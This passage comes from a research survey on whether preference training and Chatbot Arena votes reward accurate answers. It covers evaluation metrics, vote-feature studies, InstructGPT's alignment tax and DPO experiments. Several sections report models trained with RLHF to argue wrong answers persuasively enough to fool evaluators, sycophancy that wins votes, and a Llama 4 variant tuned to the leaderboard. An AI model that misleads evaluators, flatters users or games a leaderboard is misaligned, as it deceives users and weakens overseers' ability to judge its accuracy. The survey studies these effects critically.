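| QuALITY | By early 2024, within a few points of people reading without a time limit |
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions | Saturated, according to Haas and colleagues |
| SimpleQA Verified, no search | 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 |
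| FACTS Grounding | 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Index of 67 and accuracy of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026 |

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the previous Gemini model scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified. This figure and the FACTS Grounding figure are both a year old, and today's models probably do better.

Scores on AA-Omniscience show how fast recall has improved. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, and only three models were above zero. By October 2026, models had saturated enough of the questions that Artificial Analysis removed those and issued a harder version. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best index, 67, and an accuracy of 79%. This means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or abstains on the other 9% or so.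 So even the model with the best index gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't have the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the next lowest, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

None of the older reading tests is among the nine evaluations in the firm's current overall index. The nearest equivalent is GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional tasks from the data company Surge AI, based on 4,592 pages of PDF documents. Graders check each response against an average of about 13 criteria, and a response must meet all of them to pass. Older tests can still be useful for studying training, because experiments often use small models that score far below the maximum.

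### What human evaluators add

Unlike these scores, a study by Wen and colleagues on QuALITY measured what happens when a person has to decide whether to believe an answer. They gave 35 experienced readers a passage, a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument for it. The readers had three minutes to say how confident they were that the model was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to search the passage and rely on the model's argument.

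Comparing these judgements with the gold answers gives three measures:

- The *approval rate* is the share of all answers that evaluators accept as correct.
- The *evaluation error rate* is the share of all answers that evaluators judge wrongly, whether they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.
- The *human false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct.

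(The formulas that Wen and colleagues print for the last two contain the symbol for the training reward where they mean the human judgement. The definitions in words are right.)

Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and evaluators accept 35 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Approval is 55%, the evaluators' error rate is 35% and their false positive rate is 40%. After further training the model still gets 50 right, but it argues more fluently, and evaluators accept 30 of the wrong answers along with the same 35 right ones. Approval rises to 65%, so anyone who collected only approvals would conclude that the model had improved, but the evaluators' error rate has risen to 45% and their false positive rate to 60%.

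Even at constant accuracy, approval can rise because evaluators have become better at recognizing right answers. If the clearer arguments had led evaluators to accept 45 of the right answers and still only 20 of the wrong ones, approval would also be 65%, but the evaluators' error rate would have fallen to 25%. Only a comparison with gold answers can distinguish the two cases.

When comparing two models, Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that both got wrong. Otherwise the more accurate model's errors might be on harder questions, and evaluators might accept more of them for that reason alone. They also warn against treating the evaluators' confidence as a true probability, because the payment scheme was designed to discourage answers of 50%.

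### Three pitfalls

Wen and colleagues cut QuALITY's four options down to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. This raises the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 50%. A model that scores 60% with two options could know the answer to 20% of the questions and be guessing on the rest. With four options, the same score would mean that it knew about 47%. Chance also makes small differences hard to detect. On 250 questions, the number Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators, a model that guesses every time will usually score between about 44% and 56%.

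A model can also reach 50% by always choosing the same letter. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique of the work by Wen and colleagues, reports that the starting model chose B in 88.5% of cases. When the critics repeated the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, because a model that reads but often answers incorrectly could also score near 50%. If B were correct for 60% of the questions, a model that always chose B would score 60% without reading anything. Both counting how often the model picks each letter and rerunning the test with the two options swapped can reveal this pattern.

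The passage may also be too short to contain the answer. Language models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and software often cuts off the excess without warning. The training code that the critics examined cut QuALITY stories to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Even a perfect reader would know the answer only about 13% of the time and have to guess otherwise, scoring about 57%, so the test can't show whether training has improved a model's reading.

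## What do people reward when they vote between chatbot answers?

A general preference reward predicts people's choices, so it can reward accuracy only to the extent that those choices reflect it. The best-known public source of such choices is Chatbot Arena, whose operators renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad, and can keep chatting before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to use the same grading scale. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each chatbot one score instead of scoring each response, and publishes the ranking.

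In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Very little of this data is public. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that started the site, contained 33,000 conversations with votes. A later release had about 100,000 conversations from the summer of 2024, and one from Arena (2025) had 140,000 from April to July 2025. Together, the three releases cover about 0.3% of the votes. Research published as recently as November 2026 relied on the last two.

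Most companies that train models also pay people for comparisons. LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. An employer can tell annotators what to value, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and can use far fewer people. Chiang and colleagues count about 339,000 conversations from 143 annotators in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), and about 243,000 from 90,000 users in Arena as of January 2024. Arena's voters get free access to models instead of pay, and nobody tells them what "better" means. Their advantage over hired annotators is that they wrote the question and know what they wanted from it. But Chiang and colleagues expect them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble everyone else's.

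### What the votes favour

Researchers often study preference data by guessing which features matter, such as length or politeness, and testing each one. This can miss anything they didn't think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a method that finds the features in the data first:

1. They convert both responses in each pair into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
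2. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that must reconstruct each difference from only a few active features. It has 32 features to choose from and uses about four per pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the two don't match well enough.
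4. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

The table gives some of the results for Arena and HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text (Markdown formatting) | +19 |
| Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 |
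| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |

These are correlations, so a feature may win votes only because of something that usually comes with it.

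The penalty for refusing is the largest effect on Arena. In the strongest examples, Movva and colleagues found models that correctly refused toxic requests and lost to models that complied. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred such refusals. The difference makes sense because Anthropic collected part of that dataset to teach models to be harmless, while an Arena user who asks for something toxic presumably wants to get it. Developers who mix the two datasets are therefore training on contradictory judgements.

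Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers. The paper's summary calls the improvement a 37% safety gain, but it is 37 percentage points and was measured on a reward model, not a chatbot.

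HH-RLHF's penalty for uncertainty is the most worrying result for question answering. Movva and colleagues suggest that annotators reasonably want help where help is possible, but a model could learn from them to avoid expressing any uncertainty. An honest answer of "the passage doesn't say" closely resembles the responses these annotators marked down.

The study can't show how much voters care about correct answers, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They did this because correctness may dominate the votes on those questions and embeddings probably don't capture it. The 19 points for Markdown therefore come from chats that are mostly subjective.

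### How much accuracy is worth to a voter

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much factual accuracy, length, formatting and other features each contributed to 128,317 Arena votes. To measure accuracy, they had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every response from 0 to 10.

Judged accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly when an answer was badly wrong. All else equal, the average voter picks a response scored 7 over one scored 3 73% of the time, but picks a perfect 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, which by these estimates is about the same effect as raising the accuracy score from 6 to 10. But one standard deviation probably means an answer about three times as long, since lengths in the data run from 81 tokens at the 10th percentile to 1,700 at the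 90th.

Accuracy also matters less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. On those prompts, a perfect response beats one scored 7 for accuracy only 54% of the time. Voters also differ considerably. In Fradkin and colleagues' model, about 16% of them give no weight to judged accuracy, and 42% prefer answers without tables, although the average voter slightly likes tables. A single reward model trained on everyone's votes averages over these differences between prompts and voters.

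The accuracy scores are a model's judgements. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample, the two models put an estimated 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high) but often disagreed about the middle ones. Random errors in the scores would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, so the 57% figure may be somewhat too low.

In an earlier study, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o why voters might have chosen the winner in 18,319 conversations from the 2023 release. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of them, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. This doesn't mean that voters value clarity more than accuracy, because when both answers are right, even a voter who cares only about accuracy has to choose on something else.

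### Substance and flattery

Arena's voters are self-selected, so a study with recruited participants is a useful comparison. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* uses data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people in the UK and US. Each person talked to two anonymous models about a subject they chose. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, and picked an overall winner. The study has 50,769 votes with a clear winner, across 51 models.

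Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversations but couldn't get far above 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model judge that read both conversations improved this by only about one percentage point, and predictions got slightly worse with features that a language model had proposed to explain the choices. Most of the errors were on pairs of similar quality. Movva and colleagues got a similar result on a different dataset, Community Alignment, where their best reward models predicted 69% of choices. The unpredictable part could be noise or real preferences that nobody has measured. Prolific hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same pairs twice, which would help distinguish noise from real preferences.

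(Prolific also reports that a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, and thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. But a share of variation starts from zero and accuracy on a two-way choice starts from 50%, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

More encouragingly, Prolific found that "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, were about 2.5 times as common as "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering won. This ratio leaves out votes that fit neither description, such as those for an answer that was both more effective and more flattering. The margin has also shrunk, from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more votes to be decided by style.

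Prolific also measured each feature separately using *odds ratios*. An odds ratio of 1.12 means that having one standard deviation more of the feature than its opponent multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.12. In an otherwise even match, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 53%. The "pooled" column below combines all the votes, while the "within-model" column adjusts for how strong each model is overall.

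| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning an even match (within-model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, therefore has a small advantage. It had almost no correlation with how well the response achieved the user's goal, so voters weren't rewarding it as a sign of quality. Training can amplify even a small advantage. Responses with well-calibrated confidence, which hedged when appropriate, were slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

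The gap between the pooled figure (1.33) and the within-model figure (1.12) is harder to interpret, but it suggests that the models that won more often were also, on the whole, rated more sycophantic. Prolific attributes the gap to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, which would normally make the pooled figure the lower of the two. Whatever the explanation, the within-model figure is the better estimate of what voters reward in an individual response.

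Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the lower half of the preference ranking. Prolific describes their answers as careful and clinical, and finds that people prefer responses that seem more engaged. This can't be true of every reasoning model, since Google's Gemini models also reason before answering and took the first three places.

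There are two reasons for caution about HUMAINE. First, language models, not people, scored the content of the conversations, so "substance" here means what a language model rated as effective. If the judges and the voters both favor the same fluent but wrong answers, those answers count as taste wins. Second, Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people have good judgement. (Arena has a similar interest, since it sells evaluations to AI companies.) To its credit, Prolific also published the results on sycophancy and hedging, which are less flattering to its product.

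### Do longer answers win?

In HUMAINE, wordier responses did slightly worse, which contradicts most earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model for summaries was biased toward length, and longer answers have had an advantage on Arena for as long as anyone has measured the effect. Fradkin and colleagues still found an advantage for longer answers in votes from 2024 and 2025 after accounting for accuracy and formatting.

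The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Fradkin and colleagues counted tokens, whereas HUMAINE used a model to judge verbosity, and the model may call an answer verbose only when it has more words than it needs. Comments from HUMAINE's participants fit this reading, because they complained about "walls of text" from some models but praised the same models for being thorough. The studies also had different voters and took place at different times. HUMAINE's newer models may all write so much that voters no longer want longer answers. The evidence can't separate these explanations, but I would expect a reward model trained on Arena's public votes to favour longer answers, because those votes favour them, whatever the cause.

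Arena tries to remove the effect from its rankings with a method called *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k\,(s_{A,k}-s_{B,k})\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the scores of the two models, $s_{A,k}$ and $s_{B,k}$ measure style feature $k$ in their responses, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are length and several kinds of Markdown formatting. If a model wins mainly because its answers are longer, the length term accounts for those wins and the model's own score falls. Arena found that length was by far the most important style feature. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features and reported a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headers.

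In the later version, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta released a different version to the public.

Style control has two limits. First, longer answers often contain more useful information, and the formula can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the length, so it may penalise models that are simply more thorough. Second, it corrects the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes learns all of the voters' preference for style unless the developer makes a similar correction.

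### Can voters tell when an answer is wrong?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors. Annotators also reported fewer factual errors in more assertive responses, so asking them directly about accuracy didn't fully solve the problem.

Chiang and colleagues checked 160 Arena votes in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced one of two weaker models. They asked graduate students to judge the same answers after checking the facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

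They conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but the comparison was easy. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 83–89% of cases, depending on the student and the opponent. By these figures, someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the students more often than the voters did.

The students took 3–5 minutes to check each pair, at a time when the average Arena response was 269 tokens long. The average is 800 tokens in the newer votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied. At an ordinary reading speed, two responses of that length take about five minutes to read, before the voter looks anything up. Few people are likely to read and check both responses for a free website. Voters can often see whether code runs or a poem rhymes, but many people ask factual questions because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks about a long document has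 the evidence but may have asked the model in order to avoid reading it.

Voters can miss factual errors. In July 2026, Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from its conversations. Software extracted each claim that could be checked online, and AI search agents estimated the probability that it was true. In ordinary text conversations, responses contained about five of these claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. The average pair of responses therefore contained more than one false claim, so voters often have to compare answers that contain errors.

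Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with success in the votes. This is compatible with the finding of Fradkin and colleagues that accuracy matters most, because they also found that only 9% of the variation in judged accuracy was between models. The rest was between responses from the same model. Voters can consistently vote against terrible answers, and the ranking of models may still be a poor guide to which makes fewer mistakes.

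Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. In the factual part, a response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that votes kept the larger weight because the easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to say nothing. Most of the top models by votes lose points under the combined score. Newer models from nearly every company do better in the votes than older ones, but only OpenAI's models have also become steadily more accurate by Arena's measure.

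## Does training on general preferences make answers more accurate?

People comparing answers usually reject those that are badly wrong but miss many smaller errors, so training on their choices won't necessarily make a model more accurate. In experiments, accuracy has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The result seems to depend mainly on what the preference pairs contain and how heavily developers train on them.

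### InstructGPT

The best-known early evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. The researchers started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to other prompts, most of which OpenAI's customers had written. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against it.

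On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, such as summarising it or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. Labellers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

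TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, and the largest InstructGPT did so 69% of the time. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 27%, so preference training probably accounts for most of the gain. InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 was smaller, at 27 and 7 percentage points, with the two other prompts that Ouyang and colleagues tried.

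These improvements are a little surprising, because OpenAI had told the labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they produced the training data. The improvements may have occurred because the labellers could check the answers. OpenAI removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, so a labeller comparing a summary with its source had only a page or two to read.

InstructGPT's labellers also had instructions to reward honesty about uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this taught the model to hedge too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. HH-RLHF's annotators, by contrast, marked down expressions of uncertainty. A preference reward can push a model towards or away from hedging, depending on the raters and their instructions.

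### The alignment tax

The same training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an *alignment tax*, meaning a loss of performance on useful tasks caused by making a model behave the way people want. They reduced the tax with PPO-ptx, which mixes some pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "PPO" is the model trained without the added pretraining, and "PPO-ptx" is the final InstructGPT.

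| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, a conversation about a passage (F1) | No | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC (F1) | Yes | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation (%) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
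| HellaSwag (%) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a statement follows from a passage (%) | No | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE (%) | Yes | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO-ptx adds a third term to the usual objective of reward minus a penalty. In the notation used earlier, the penalty has weight $1/\beta$ (Ouyang and colleagues write this weight as $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means a stronger penalty), and the policy maximises

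$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the new term rewards the policy for still predicting that text well. The constant $\gamma$ sets the term's weight, and the team used 27.8. For every response the policy generated, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text.

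The remedy, PPO-ptx, restored most of the lost performance and hardly changed how much labellers liked the answers. With worked examples in the prompt, it caught up with GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0. Without them, it was still 4 points behind on SQuAD 2.0 and 12 behind on DROP. It was also 3 to 5 points behind at translating French into English, with or without examples.

A simpler remedy would be to increase the KL penalty. The team tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty's weight to 100 times its default. The reward fell a lot, and the scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP never fully recovered. This may be because the penalty only measures changes in how the policy responds to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly protect the model's behavior on other kinds of text, whereas training on pretraining data does.

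### How much of the loss was answer format?

SQuAD 2.0 and DROP scores fall when a model puts a correct answer in a full sentence, so some of the drop after preference training may not have been a loss of reading ability. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drop came from longer answers, but their results provide some evidence.

PPO cut the F1 score on DROP by about half when the prompt contained no examples. Answer format could in principle explain the whole loss, because a model that put every correct answer in a sentence three times as long as the answer would also lose half its F1. When the prompt included examples with short answers, the loss shrank from 14 points to 7. This suggests that format accounted for a good part of the loss, though the examples may have helped in other ways too.

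Format is a less convincing explanation for SQuAD 2.0, where PPO lost 21 points without examples and 18 with them. Even the prompts "without examples" could include earlier questions and answers about the same paragraph, so the model had often already seen how short the answers should be. Unanswerable questions may have contributed, because the prompt told the model to reply "Not in background" to these, and a model that said this in its own words would have received little or no credit.

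The researchers score HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model doesn't write an answer. PPO still lowered the score by 3 to 4 points, so chatty answers can't explain the entire loss of accuracy. But PPO gained 10 to 14 points on RTE, which also requires reading a passage and is scored the same way. RTE has only 277 questions, but a gain that large makes it hard to argue that PPO damaged reading in general.

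Comparing probabilities can also make a model look less accurate than it is. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested a small chat-tuned Gemma 4 model on MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. The model scored 29%, close to guessing, when the questions were in plain text without the formatting that chat models are trained on. After further training on ordinary text, it scored 53%. The paper attributes the low first score to the format of the test.

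*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports an apparent loss of accuracy that came mostly from how answers were scored. Yuan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a version of DPO and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. One task was to extract a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. Partway through training, measured accuracy on this task fell to 62%, but most of the "errors" were harmless changes such as writing "1" for "Item 1". Accuracy was 99% when the scoring allowed for these changes. By the end of training, the model had lost about half a point.

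The model lost 30 points on a second task, choosing one of five labels for a user's query. Some of the loss came from formatting, because for a while the model often failed to produce a valid label. But it also chose the wrong label increasingly often as training went on. None of the preference pairs involved this task, and most favoured answers of about 200 words, which may be why the score fell most on a task that required only a label. Yuan's pairs were synthetic, so the experiment tests the training method rather than human preferences.

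### Training on Arena data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested whether training on data from Chatbot Arena makes a model better in general or only at the Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena conversations. The rest of the data covered instruction following, other languages, mathematics and code.

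They then used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta. They also tested all three models on MMLU.

| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU accuracy didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena, but the evidence that Arena data did harm is weak. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The 2.1-point drop with 30% Arena data is too large for that, but the researchers trained each model only once, and the drop mostly disappeared when they added more Arena data. Arena data also displaced other training data that might have helped on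 MMLU.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The models learned to imitate text from Arena conversations, without a reward model trained on the votes. The experiment therefore shows the value of having seen Arena's questions and the kind of answers given there. That value may be considerable because the questions repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts they examined appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

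In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static benchmark of 500 items judged by a language model, with no human votes, so a gain there doesn't show a gain on the live Arena. Singh and colleagues had justified using it by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's. LMArena's objection still holds, because a test can rank existing models almost perfectly and stop doing so once developers train on similar data. But the objection only concerns the size of the gain on the Arena, and doesn't explain why a model could improve so much on Arena's own prompts without getting any better at MMLU.

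Both sides have an interest in the outcome. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has many authors who work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

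Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and competes with Arena for business, reports that when someone asked the experimental version what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and didn't answer the question. One example from a competitor isn't strong evidence, but the style fits what is known about Arena voters' preferences.

Meta had also privately tested many versions before the release. Singh and colleagues counted 27, though this is approximate because they identified the maker of each anonymous model by asking the model. They argue that a company can inflate its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. LMArena replies that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. It estimates that picking the best of 50 adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to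 under 52%, and says that new votes soon remove this advantage.

LMArena's argument applies only to luck. New votes will correct the score of a version that happened to get generous voters, but they will confirm a high score that came from people liking emojis and long answers. LMArena also says that any substantial boost must come from real improvements to the model, but this assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement.

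The episode shows that a company could tune a model to do much better in Arena votes than the one it released. Determining whether the tuning made the model less accurate would require factual test results for both versions.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most recent experiments use DPO and start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more informative experiments. The researchers trained seven models on general preference pairs labelled partly by people and partly by other models. GPT-4o-mini then graded the factual reliability of the trained models' responses from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage that scored below 5.

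| Model | Before | After DPO | After DPO with corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less reliable. The two that improved had started with the most errors. One explanation is that preference pairs teach a weak model to avoid blatant mistakes, while a better model already makes few of those and mainly learns to sound confident. Seven models are too few to be sure, and the smallest changes may be due to chance.

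For the last column, Chaduvula and colleagues swapped the labels when the preferred response contained a factual error and the rejected one didn't. They also made the model learn more strongly from pairs in which only the preferred response was factual. With these changes, all seven models did better than with ordinary DPO, and six did better than their starting point, so much of the harm seems to come from the preferences and not from DPO itself. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the factual labels and the final grades, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini labels as factual.

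The amount of training matters too. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two models with DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Average scores on five tests, covering knowledge, science questions, instruction following, code and mathematics, fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

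Llama lost only 1.1 points when trained on a random 5% of the pairs, and it still got most of the benefit. The share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability rose by 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 points when it trained on all the data. The other 95% of the data therefore accounted for about a fifth of the benefit and four-fifths of the loss. Training on a carefully chosen 5% did better still, with a loss of 0.9 points and a gain of 10.8.

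To find which pairs do the most damage, Kim and colleagues also sorted the data by how strongly the original model favoured one response over the other, and trained a separate model on each fifth. The model trained on the most extreme pairs lost 3.5 points, and the one trained on the mildest lost 0.1. The extreme pairs also taught the model less about people's preferences. If the model already strongly favours the response people chose, it has little left to learn, and if it strongly favours the other one, training has to change it a great deal. Repeating the data can also do harm. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) found that all the methods it tested could reduce benchmark scores by the fifth pass.

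Preference training often makes little difference to scores on accuracy tests when the data and settings are well chosen. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, found no consistent loss compared with the supervised starting model on six tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, the preference stage raised a Qwen3 model's average over six tests by 0.2 points and lowered a Gemma 4 model's by 2.1. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five preference datasets and found that a code dataset mainly improved results on code, while a broad, carefully assembled dataset gave the best average results.

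A drop in accuracy after RLHF may also come from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four older models before and after each stage of training on HH-RLHF. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, apparently in relative terms. Most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses. Comparing only the original and final models would have made RLHF appear responsible for it.

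The clearest recent gains come from preference pairs made for one kind of task. *Empathy by Design* (2025) reports that DPO on healthcare conversations raised automatic scores for factual consistency by about 7–10%. *TrueBrief* (2026) used DPO to make small models' summaries more faithful to their sources, with pairs in which the rejected summary contained invented or distorted information. Faithfulness fell when the researchers put far more errors into the rejected summaries, perhaps because very obvious errors teach a model little about subtle ones.

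## Why does preference training encourage agreement and overconfidence?

Preference training can change how a model responds to a user who is wrong without changing its test scores. Test questions are neutral, but real users often say what they think the answer is. If the people who supply preference pairs prefer responses that confirm such opinions, the reward model learns to score those responses highly, and the policy learns to produce them.

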